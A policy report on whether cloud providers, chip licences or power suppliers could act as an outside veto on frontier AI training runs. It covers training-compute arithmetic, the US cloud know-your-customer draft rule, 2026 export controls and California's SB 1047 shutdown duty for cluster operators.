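# Compute providers and chip-level controls as an outside check on frontier AI training

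## What a veto over a training run would require

A training run produces an AI model such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude. It is a long computation in which software adjusts the internal numbers of a neural network (its weights) until the network predicts its training data well. A frontier run, one of the largest of its time, uses tens of thousands of specialised chips or more for weeks or months. Two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, rent almost all of this hardware. A few companies design the chips, and one company in Taiwan fabricates nearly all of them. Because developers depend on these other firms to train their next models, researchers and lawmakers have asked whether one of the firms, or a control inside the chip, could let an outsider block a training run.

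A compute veto is the power of a party outside the developer to stop a training run from starting or continuing. Compute is the processing capacity that trains or runs a model. It is measured in FLOP; one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A run's size is its total FLOP, and a machine's speed is its FLOP per second. Some laws impose duties when a run exceeds a certain total, called a training threshold. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP.

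### What happens during a run

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the making of a model into design, training and enhancement, and training takes the most computation. The total depends mainly on the number of weights, the amount of data and how often the run reuses that data. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six operations times the number of weights in use times the number of word fragments the network reads. By that rule, training a model with a trillion weights on 17 trillion fragments takes about 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP).

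One good chip would need roughly 8,000 years to complete a frontier training run. Developers instead use a cluster of many chips connected by fast networking. Each chip works through a share of the data and constantly exchanges corrections with the others. Because hardware fails, the software also saves a copy of the weights at intervals. Those copies matter for a veto because a developer that loses its cluster in the third week can resume from the last copy, provided it still has that copy and access to other suitable machines.

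### Who stands between the developer and the machine

*What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the five largest designers of AI chips had shipped roughly 20 million by late 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and over 66% of the computing capacity. Most designers have their chips made by TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron and on lithography machines made only by ASML in the Netherlands. Huawei, the main exception, uses a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC. It accounted for about 6% of chips in 2025.

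These upstream firms have great power over the supply of chips but are poorly placed to stop a particular training run. TSMC could stop supplying Nvidia, but it cannot shut down a cluster that an Nvidia customer has already built. Refusing to sell chips also works slowly. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. To monitor or control a chip after selling it, a designer would need a hardware-enabled mechanism, a function in or attached to the chip that reports or limits its use. One proposed version is an operating licence, a signed digital permission without which the chip stops or slows down.

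A cluster operator that rents out its machines is a compute provider, and it can cut a customer off directly. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent from several of these companies and from CoreWeave, a smaller provider, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to parent companies that own enormous amounts of compute.

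The electricity supplier, the last party here, can cut power to a whole site, but that would also stop every other customer's work there. The supplier also can't directly see what the chips are computing. Many sites don't rely on the grid alone, either. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes companies that connect to the grid and build their own power plants, often for the same data centre.

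### Why compute and not something else

A government that wants to restrain AI development could try to control compute, data, algorithms, finished models or people. The standard argument for choosing compute is in a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, who credit Tim Hwang with drawing attention to the subject in 2018. The argument rests on four properties. Compute is detectable, because a large run needs thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. It is excludable, because a seller can withhold a physical chip, whereas data, code and weights are easy to copy. It is also quantifiable, and a small number of firms dominate several steps of its supply. The paper lists a dozen possible policies, one of which, "preventing risky training runs via multiparty control", is close to a veto. Sastry and colleagues say they disagree about which of the dozen, if any, would be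 desirable.

The four properties have held up unevenly. Supply is still concentrated, as Nvidia's and TSMC's market shares show. Finding the sites is also quite practical. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* tracks the growth of a single data centre in Memphis using satellite and drone images, a model of its cooling equipment and company disclosures. Exclusion is less reliable than the theory suggests. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, despite US export controls. (An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a 2022 Nvidia chip.) The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China.

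Measurement is the weakest of the four in practice. Sastry and colleagues wrote that outsiders could easily verify computing power, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the systems set up by the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' own figures. None had an independent technical way to check the totals or whether developers had disclosed every relevant run.

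Another difficulty is that FLOP only roughly track what a model can do. Epoch AI publishes an index that merges many benchmarks into one score. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, scores 147 and took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, though Epoch AI marks that estimate as speculative. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, scores 150 and took an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, so the Chinese model has comparable ability nine months later, with about a fiftieth of the computation. A veto over very large runs could delay the first model with some dangerous ability, but it would do much less about the models that follow.

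### How long a run takes

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips of the H100 class. Each can do about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers at its theoretical peak. Real training loses time to communication and memory, so assume 40% utilisation, or 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. The whole cluster then does

4 × 10^14 × 100,000 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second.

Training at about 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second performs about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP, a total that US policymakers have used as a threshold, takes about 29 days.

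The same run would cost about $140 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, near the middle of the range that Epoch AI uses for H100s. With Epoch AI's allowances for cooling and other equipment, it would draw nearly 130 megawatts on average. A run this large would have to be deliberate, and an operator would notice the load.

Newer chips shorten the time. Epoch AI equates about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors with 278,000 H100s, so each GB200 does the work of about two and a half H100s. Lower precision also shortens it, because halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, and developers now commonly use 8-bit or even 4-bit formats. Every row of the table assumes 40% utilisation. The last row is for a hypothetical run using all of Colossus 2, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in August 2026.

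| Cluster | Days to 10^25 FLOP | Days to 10^26 FLOP | Days to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s, 16-bit | 2.9 | 29 | 289 |
| 100,000 GB200s, 16-bit | 1.1 | 11 | 115 |
| 100,000 GB200s, 8-bit | 0.6 | 6 | 57 |
| All of Colossus 2, 16-bit | 0.3 | 2.6 | 26 |

In practice, a site like Colossus 2 serves several users at once, so the bottom row is a limit rather than a forecast. That limit is changing quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

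### The largest runs of 2026

Outsiders know little about the largest training runs. For a long time Epoch AI listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That run took an estimated 246 million H100-hours, 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and $490 million, though Epoch AI warns that these numbers rest on company statements that are often vague. Its August table has no compute estimate for most of the leading models of 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

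The best public figure for a later model is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a *New York Times* calculation that its training took nearly 10^27 operations. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips. The chips were from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200. The two reports are reasonably consistent, since the table gives two to four months for 10^27 FLOP on such a cluster, depending on precision.

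Faster chips have not made frontier runs short, because developers have used the extra speed to train with more compute. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In a separate analysis, it found that longer training accounted for about a third of the total growth since 2018. But developers now need less time to cross any fixed compute threshold. An authority may have months to stop the largest run of the year, but only a week to stop a run before it passes 10^26 FLOP.

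### Coded locks and civilian custody

The United States once divided authority over nuclear weapons in a similar way. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of the warheads to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, and the armed forces could take possession only at the president's direction. Custody passed to the military in stages during the 1950s. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for weapons in NATO's European forces, so that the soldiers guarding a weapon could not arm it without a code from higher command. An operating licence for chips uses the same idea as these locks, and a cloud operator with a veto is a little like the civilian custodian. But ownership and motives differ. Warheads belonged to the state, had one purpose and earned no rental income, whereas compute is a commercial good with millions of ordinary uses. The firms that hold it also have interests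 the Commission never had, because a cloud company loses revenue when it refuses a run and may be the customer's investor or competitor.

### Five questions for any proposed veto

Whether a given law, contract or chip design amounts to a compute veto depends on the answers to five questions.

1. **Can the outside party see the run coming?** A compute provider starts with an advantage here. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, point out that it already has billing records and basic data on how customers use its hardware, which is probably enough to recognise a large training run and estimate its size. A know-your-customer rule, a duty borrowed from banking to establish who a customer is, would attach a name. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested them against a customer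 who disguises the work. Big customers are also busy all the time. OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and serving users, and Epoch AI estimates that most of its 2024 research compute went to experiments, not final training runs. A provider can watch a million chips at full load and still have to work out which of them are training the next model.

2. **May it refuse?** An operator can nearly always switch a machine off. Whether it has the right to is a matter of law and contract, and a provider that cuts off a paying customer without grounds can expect a lawsuit. Governments do sometimes hand private firms a duty to refuse. Heim and colleagues give the example of airlines, which must deny boarding in response to specified violations.

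3. **Does the refusal take effect before the run is finished?** Thirty days' notice is longer than the 29-day run in the example above. Once training ends, the weights are a file that the developer can copy and run elsewhere on far fewer chips. Even a prompt refusal only moves the run if another provider will take the customer and its saved weights.

4. **Is it independent of the developer?** Microsoft owns data centres that OpenAI uses, and Amazon owns others that Anthropic uses. At Meta's Prometheus site, owner and user are the same company. Heim and colleagues want their proposed duties to cover such in-house operators, so that a developer could not escape by failing to count itself as a customer. That would bring the records within a regulator's reach. It would not create a second party with a reason to say no.

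5. **Who can review its refusal?** A mistaken or malicious refusal could cost a developer months, and a party that can refuse one run can demand favours for allowing the next. Sastry and colleagues count the concentration of power among the main dangers of governing compute and ask for substantive and procedural safeguards on every control. For a veto, the minimum would be stated grounds and an appeal to someone other than the party that refused. The appeal also has to be quick, because a developer whose chips stand idle for a year while a court deliberates has lost the run whatever the court decides.

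## The US plan for cloud companies to report large training runs

In 2023 Microsoft suggested a know-your-customer rule, like the one for banks, for companies that rent out AI chips. Egan and Heim (2023) developed the idea in detail in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They started from a gap in export controls. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet, and US providers had no duty to check who was renting. Egan and Heim favored monitoring and restricting particular Chinese customers and opposed a blanket ban, because a provider can see how much compute a customer uses and cut it off at any time, while an exported chip can't be recalled.

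Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a provider would calculate each customer's total FLOP from the chip-hours on its bill. The training threshold would start at about the size of the runs that produced GPT-4 and Claude 2, which were among the leading models at the time, and the government would revise it regularly. The provider would set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. Before passing the threshold, a customer would have to prove its identity, name its owners and describe in general terms what it wanted the compute for, or lose access. Egan and Heim also wanted the government to be able to direct a provider to pause or stop serving anyone who broke the rules.

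Egan and Heim saw some reasons for caution in the history of banking rules. US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. Customers also learned to split payments to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice known as structuring. Complying with financial crime rules cost US financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. Egan and Heim expected a compute scheme to cost far less, since only a handful of customers could afford a training run large enough to be reported.

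### From a hacking order to an AI rule

The government already had a half-finished scheme to adapt. Hackers linked to Russia had broken into US government networks in 2020, partly through Microsoft's cloud services. In January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies verify their foreign customers. Industry resistance then stalled the work, according to Allison and Triolo's *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (2024).

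President Biden revived it in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI safety. Cloud companies would now also have to report when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The order provisionally set the threshold for these reports at 10^26 operations on a very large, fast-networked cluster. It also set a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA, but that threshold applied only to a separate requirement that developers report their own training runs.

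Commerce combined the two orders in a single draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs its export controls. The draft did not repeat the threshold of 10^26. Fist (2024) pointed out in *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* that its only number was a vague reference to models with at least tens of billions of parameters, or weights. Commerce planned to publish the technical conditions later. The law firm Morrison Foerster warned clients in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that without narrow conditions the definition could cover any sufficiently large model.

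### What the draft required

The draft covered US companies that rent out servers and storage, including US resellers, and it concerned only their foreign customers. Providers would have to identify every foreign customer, whatever the customer did with the servers, but report a customer's activity only if it involved training a large model.

To check a customer's identity, a provider would collect names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and IP addresses, and find out who ultimately owned the account. It could adapt its procedures to its size and business risks. Commerce could exempt a provider that followed approved security practices.

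A provider would have fifteen days to report after learning of a transaction that could lead to a training run. The report would name the customer and give the expected compute, the planned start and end dates, and details of the model and the training method. It would also cover the customer's cybersecurity, including any past breaches that might have exposed model weights. Providers don't normally have much of this information. Allison and Triolo expected them to rely on customers for it, which would have brought back the self-reporting that an outside check is meant to replace.

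The plan also covered foreign resellers, which buy capacity from a US company and rent it to others. A US provider would have to make its foreign resellers identify their customers and report large training runs, and then pass the reports to Commerce. It would also have to stop any reseller that failed to report from selling the provider's services.

The draft also let Commerce restrict customers through "special measures". After an investigation, Commerce could order providers to refuse or limit accounts for a particular foreign person or for customers from a country. It first had to find a pattern of malicious cyber activity using US cloud services, or a significant number of people in that country engaged in such activity. Providers would have up to 180 days to comply, and a restriction would lapse after 365 days unless Commerce extended it.

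### After the order's revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for reporting training runs. The revocation did not affect his 2021 order, which was the basis for the identity checks, but Commerce does not appear to have finished that part of the plan either. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the draft as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

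In November 2026 the US government turned to cloud computing again, this time through export controls. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Commerce Department had decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing capacity was not an export. A data centre in a third country could therefore buy restricted US chips and rent them to a Chinese company. The new rule, in force since 19 November, narrows that exception. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies using such data centres to get around existing restrictions.

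Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain companies. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Compute is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, counted across linked data centres. Operators already above that limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

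Total processing performance multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit corresponds to roughly 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP. The November rule therefore applies far below the scale of a frontier run, but only to customers from certain countries, regardless of what they train or whether they train anything. To comply, an operator has to find out where a customer's ultimate parent is based, so the rule indirectly brings back a kind of know-your-customer duty, but not the duty to report training runs. A US laboratory can rent any number of chips without triggering the new licence requirement.

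### What an operator can tell without reading the code

The technical side of the plan has lasted better than the legal side. Heim and colleagues describe four roles for a compute provider:

- A **securer** protects the customer's weights, data and algorithms from theft.
- A **record keeper** stores information on who used how much compute, so that investigators can trace a model after an incident.
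- A **verifier** actively checks what customers declare, for example that several small runs were not really one large one.
- An **enforcer** limits or cuts off access.

The Commerce Department's draft relied mostly on record keeping, with some identity verification. Providers already routinely cut off whole accounts. Stopping one model without interrupting the customer's other work is much harder, because the provider would have to see the customer's code or data.

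A cloud operator can look for frontier training runs by checking its customers' orders. It first lists the hardware set-ups it offers that could train a frontier model in a reasonable time, and there will be only a few. It can then look more closely at the small group of customers who rent on that scale, with tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast network, and ignore almost everyone else.

The next step is to estimate the size of the work from the chips and hours on the bill. Suppose a customer rents 60,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, and uses them at 34% of their peak 16-bit speed:

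60,000 × 10^15 × 0.34 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

Heim and colleagues say a run of 10^26 operations needs roughly this cluster, but by this arithmetic about 38,000 chips would be enough. The customer's bill doesn't show the true utilisation, but it does put an upper limit on the computation. At 100% utilisation, the same cluster would perform 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP, or roughly double that if the customer trains with 8-bit numbers. An estimate this rough can rule out a frontier run for most customers, but it can't show that a large customer carried one out, because the same chips could have trained ten smaller models or answered users' questions.

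Network records help distinguish training from serving users. During training, traffic between chips follows regular patterns, and the cluster exchanges little data with outside networks. A cluster that serves users constantly receives requests and sends answers. The operator also knows which machines can communicate, and so which could have worked on the same run.

Power readings provide another check, because a machine draws far more electricity under load than when idle, and a long training run keeps the load fairly steady. Power use is not exactly proportional to the work, so the operator has to calibrate its estimate for each type of chip. Some operators also read counters on the chips that record how busy the processing cores are, which gives a closer estimate of the operations performed.

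The operator can also ask the customer what the cluster is for, compare the answer with these records, and investigate if the two don't match. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, and learned that they often already collect such measurements to improve their services.

It is less certain how reliable the classification would be. The 95% accuracy that Ansari cites comes from a set of more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips, and other researchers reached similar figures using power readings alone. But the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few hardware set-ups, so the data was tidier than a commercial cloud's would be. A 5% error rate could also be too high. If an operator checked 1,000 jobs and five were frontier runs, it would wrongly flag about 50 of the others. Training methods also change. Developers now make heavy use of reinforcement learning,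 in which a model generates large amounts of text and learns from the results, so part of the run looks like serving users.

None of these records shows what data the customer used. That matters for the biological threshold of 10^23, which 1,000 H100s could pass in about three days. A run that small would not stand out, and the operator could not tell whether it used protein sequences or English text. Heim and colleagues suggest that secure areas inside chips might one day let a customer prove what kind of data it used without revealing the data, but in 2024 nobody had fully validated the technique in commercial use.

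### Looking for one run in several pieces

A reporting threshold gives some customers a reason to divide their work, just as the $10,000 threshold in banking gave some customers a reason to split their transactions. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) use the term "compute structuring" for splitting or disguising work to avoid regulation. They consider developers who split a run over time, split it between accounts or providers, or disguise training as something else.

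The method assumes that fewer than ten providers can host a frontier run, and that these providers record the measurements described above, know who their customers are, and share information about large jobs with one another or with a regulator. It also assumes that the developer wants to finish within about 18 months, before its model becomes obsolete.

The assumption that providers will share information with each other is the furthest from current practice. Egan and Heim noted that US antitrust law may limit what competitors can share, although the authorities have allowed them to share information about cyber threats. Another weakness is that the method adds up work under a customer's name, which may be false. Fist observed in his article on the Commerce draft that anyone who can afford a frontier training run can also afford false papers and shell companies.

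Detection has two stages. In the first, the software checks each job's total operations, its operations per second and the bandwidth between its machines. It labels the job "training" if all three are high and "potentially training" if only one or two are. Seferis and Fist suggest a low limit for total operations, flagging jobs from 10^24 where the law sets a threshold of 10^26, because smaller jobs can add up to a large run.

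In the second stage, the software adds up all of a customer's flagged jobs over every possible period. It combines jobs that follow one another, and jobs that run at the same time while exchanging a lot of data. A person inspects the customer's work if the total passes the legal threshold, or if the combined speed would be enough to complete a frontier run within three to four years. A developer could avoid inspection by working more slowly than that, but its model would be behind the frontier by the time it finished.

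This speed limit is quite strict. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, it is about 10^18 FLOP per second, or 2,000 to 2,600 H100s at 40% utilisation. Many customers with no plans to train a frontier model could rent that many chips, and inspectors would have to look at all of them. Seferis and Fist accept this because they would rather have false alarms than miss a dangerous run, and they expect few enough large customers to keep the work manageable.

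Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible, but they only reasoned through the possible cases and did not test the method on any provider's records. Parts of the reasoning are convincing. Splitting a run over time does not change the total computation, and a customer who disguises training can add false activity but can't remove the computation that the training needs. The case for detecting pieces that run simultaneously is weaker, since it relies on the pieces needing to exchange large amounts of data. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that cut this traffic about 500-fold, though only for models of up to a billion weights on four servers. They argue that the remaining traffic would still be visible at frontier scale, but concede that the method would fail if the pieces could train almost independently.

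More efficient training makes a fixed reporting threshold less effective, even if no developer tries to evade it. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year, so regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold. The developer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro could have trained it on a US cloud, without splitting up the run, and stayed below a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order.

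### Objections from customers and allies

Foreign developers had reason to dislike the Commerce draft. Fist asked whether a French AI laboratory would want its American cloud supplier, often a direct competitor, to track the models it was developing. A group of French experts raised similar concerns about privacy and trade secrets in a report to President Macron, and warned that the US plans could "reinforce American dominance". Allison and Triolo wrote that, without a clear understanding of how Washington would decide to cut customers off, allied governments also had reason to worry about that power.

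One reply to the privacy objection is that large training runs involve a few corporations and very little personal data. Heim and colleagues point out that European privacy law mainly protects individuals. An operator can also estimate a run's size from records it already keeps. This is a reasonable defence of a narrow scheme for frontier runs, but the draft also covered the identity of every foreign customer, however small. Heim and colleagues left that broader check out of their analysis, but noted criticism that it would do little against hackers and would harm privacy and US competitiveness.

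Allison and Triolo proposed a better way to protect trade secrets. Developers could report to their own governments, which would share selected information with one another. The cloud company would only confirm that the developer had given notice, so it would no longer collect a rival's training plans. But this would require an agreement between governments, and including China would be hard.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of the world market for rented computing infrastructure in 2024, and companies that commented on an earlier version of the plan predicted that restrictions would send customers to foreign rivals. Egan and Heim replied that a high threshold would affect few customers, and only the providers best able to bear the cost. They agreed that the United States could not act alone forever and proposed an international body like the one that sets standards against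 money laundering. Fist thought that where a foreign cloud could easily replace an American one, it might be better to keep the customer and continue monitoring it than to exclude it. This is a good argument for requiring reports, but also an argument against using cloud providers to block training runs.

### Could the plan have stopped a run?

Commerce's draft would have given the government a fair chance of learning about a large foreign run, perhaps before it began, but very little power to stop it. Heim and colleagues found no explicit authority for the government to make a provider halt a foreign customer's run on the grounds that someone might misuse the model later. Special measures required evidence of malicious cyber activity, which might not exist for a laboratory training its first powerful model.

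The process would also have been slow. A provider could take fifteen days to file its report, Commerce would then have to investigate, and the provider would have up to 180 days to obey an order. On a large cluster, a run of 10^26 FLOP can finish within a month, and one ten times as large within four months, so the run would be over unless the provider acted well before the deadline.

The draft would have changed nothing for OpenAI, Anthropic and other US developers. Executive Order 14110 required them to report their own large training runs but created no means of checking those reports. Microsoft could have known from its own records that OpenAI was training a model above the threshold, but it would have had no duty to tell anyone. A developer training on its own cluster had no outside provider that could report the run.

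This gap came from the laws behind the order. The cloud companies' duties rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president control dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. The developers' duties rested on the Defense Production Act, which let the government demand information but, in Heim and colleagues' reading, did not provide for ongoing checks. They thought extending the scheme to American developers would probably take new legislation. That legislation would have to settle when a developer may use large amounts of compute, who can order a provider to stop a run, and how the developer can appeal.

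## California's SB 1047 and the duty to be able to shut a customer down

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have covered the American developers missing from the federal plan. It was mainly about developers of very large models, who would have had to write safety plans, test their models and hire auditors. One short section would have required companies that rent out computers to check any customer, American or foreign, who used enough compute to train such a model, and to be able to shut that customer's work down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

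The bill applied to "covered models", which at first meant models trained with more than 10^26 operations and costing more than $100 million to train at average cloud prices. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million threshold.

### What section 22604 required

Section 22604 of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to anyone operating a "computing cluster" whose customer used enough compute to train a covered model. The operator needed written policies and procedures to:

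1. obtain the customer's identity, business purpose, payment details, email address and telephone contact;
2. assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
3. repeat both checks before each use, if the customer used that much compute repeatedly;
4. keep the IP addresses from which the customer reached the cluster, with dates and times;
5. keep records of its own actions under the section for seven years, and give them to the state's Attorney General on request;
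6. have the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of any resources training or operating models under the customer's control.

The sixth duty required an operator to be able to stop a developer from serving users of its current model as well as from training its next one. Developers often rent machines from one provider for both. Shutting down the service would help if a finished model turned out to be dangerous, but it would also cut off everyone relying on it. The bill required developers, but not operators, to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

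The bill did not specify how long training could take when judging whether a customer's compute was "sufficient" to train a covered model. At 40% utilisation, 2,000 H100s would perform 10^26 FLOP in about four years, so on a literal reading a fairly modest customer with a long contract might have met that test. The bill also did not define "operate". One company may own the chips while another rents them and resells the capacity, and either could claim that the other was the operator.

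Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would have had to ask for an operator's records, whereas Commerce's draft rule would have made providers report large foreign runs without being asked. According to the unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the operator would hand over records of what it had done to comply but could withhold its customer records.

The bill set a civil penalty of up to $50,000 for an operator's first violation of these rules and $100,000 for each later one, capped at $10 million for related violations. At $2 per chip-hour, a cluster of 100,000 H100s rents for $200,000 an hour, so the first penalty equaled 15 minutes of rent and the cap about two days. Developers faced much larger penalties, up to 10% of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General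 could seek a penalty from an operator without showing either. A court could also order an operator to comply, which would probably have worried a large cloud company more than the fine.

### How large a cluster had to be

The bill defined a computing cluster as a set of machines that could be used to train AI and had a combined theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second. Data centre networking of more than 100 gigabits per second had to connect the machines "transitively", meaning that a chain of fast links between two machines was enough, even without a direct cable. Two sites with only a slower link between them were therefore separate clusters.

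The number of chips this takes depends on the precision of the arithmetic. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers:

10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision

10^20 ÷ (2 × 10^15) = 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision

The bill did not specify a numerical precision. "Theoretical maximum" suggests the fastest format a chip supports, which would make 50,000 the better reading. But an operator with 80,000 H100s could have argued that it fell below the limit. For Nvidia's newer GB200 processors, the corresponding figures are roughly 40,000 and 20,000. US export controls avoid this problem because their measure, total processing performance, already adjusts for the number of bits.

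The ambiguity affected clusters that could train a covered model. The 60,000 H100s in Heim and colleagues' example fall outside the definition at 16-bit precision but inside it at 8-bit. A cluster of 49,000 H100s would have fallen outside it at either precision, although a customer could use one to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about two months at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation.

Numerical precision also affected the cost test. Training with 8-bit numbers halves the chip-hours, so a run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s would cost about $70 million instead of $140 million. That is below the bill's $100 million threshold, so the model would not have been covered. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June analysis of the bill, noted that the legislature might one day have to change the $100 million figure as costs fell. The largest runs of 2026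 would still easily have been covered. GPT-6 Astra's training, for example, used nearly 10^27 operations, about ten times the initial compute threshold.

### A shutdown switch without rules for its use

The final bill named no event that would require an operator to shut a customer down, and no one who could order it to. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), describes an earlier version with a duty to be able to shut down "in the event of an emergency", but the Assembly committee's amendments removed those words in June.

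The June version would still have had a proposed state office, the Frontier Model Division, issue guidance on which AI incidents were likely to amount to a state of emergency. That guidance might have connected the operator's ability to shut a customer down to the governor's emergency powers. The legislature later dropped the division, and the final bill contained no such guidance. Developers had to describe in their safety plans when they would carry out a shutdown of their own, but operators did not have to write down any conditions for shutting a customer down.

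If a developer had rented 100,000 H100s under the bill and told the provider that it was about to train a covered model, the provider would have recorded the answer and let the run begin. If one of the provider's engineers had become worried ten days later, the provider could have stopped the run, but the bill gave it no duty to do so and no protection if the customer sued. Even after a shutdown, the developer could have taken its saved weights to another provider, and section 22604 did not require the first provider to warn the second.

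In an August 2024 letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) pointed out that the Attorney General could seek an injunction to enforce any part of the bill, even before any harm had occurred. If a developer had started training without a safety plan, for example, a court might have ordered it to stop, and the provider's shutdown switch would have made the order easier to carry out. But the case had to rest on a violation, so the Attorney General would have had no clear grounds for stopping a run by a developer that had met all its duties. A provider that had installed the switch but declined to use it would not have broken section 22604.

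The shutdown duty might still have made providers work out in advance how to stop a very large customer safely, and perhaps how to stop one model without interrupting the customer's other work. It would also have provided a backup if a developer lost control of its own systems, for instance to an intruder who had taken over its cloud account. But the bill did little to ensure that the backup would work, since it required no drills and its annual independent audits covered only the developers' duties.

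### Developers with their own clusters

Section 22604 applied only when a customer used the cluster. A developer that trains on its own machines has no customer, so Meta could have trained a covered model at its Prometheus site without any of these checks. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, likewise describes the affected companies as those that "operate and rent out" a very large cluster. Google's position was less clear, because the bill did not say whether one part of a company could be another part's customer. The definition of an operator excluded government bodies.

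An earlier draft had a bigger gap because it excluded computing clusters from the definition of a developer. The Assembly committee asked whether OpenAI could escape the developers' duties by buying a cluster and using it only for its own training, and it rewrote the definition to prevent this. Under the final bill, a developer with its own machines had to be able to shut down its own training runs, but no outside company had to be able to do so.

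### Objections to the operator duties

Trade associations led the opposition to this part of the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), issued with a coalition shortly before the final votes, called the customer checks "intrusive and unreasonable". The coalition objected that operators would have to collect personal data and predict what customers intended to do, and that developers would have to install a "kill switch". It expected this to violate customers' privacy and security and drive them away from US cloud companies.

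Part of this criticism was out of date. The coalition quoted a duty to predict whether a customer would "deploy" a covered model, but the June amendments had changed "deploy" to "train". Training is easier for a provider to predict, because a run on this scale needs a large and unusual order. The final bill also let operators accept a company's contact details in place of an individual's, which weakened the privacy objection. The worry about losing customers is more plausible, since a foreign developer might not want an American supplier to be able to shut down its work. But that supplier could already turn its machines off, and few companies outside the United States could have offered a cluster of this size.

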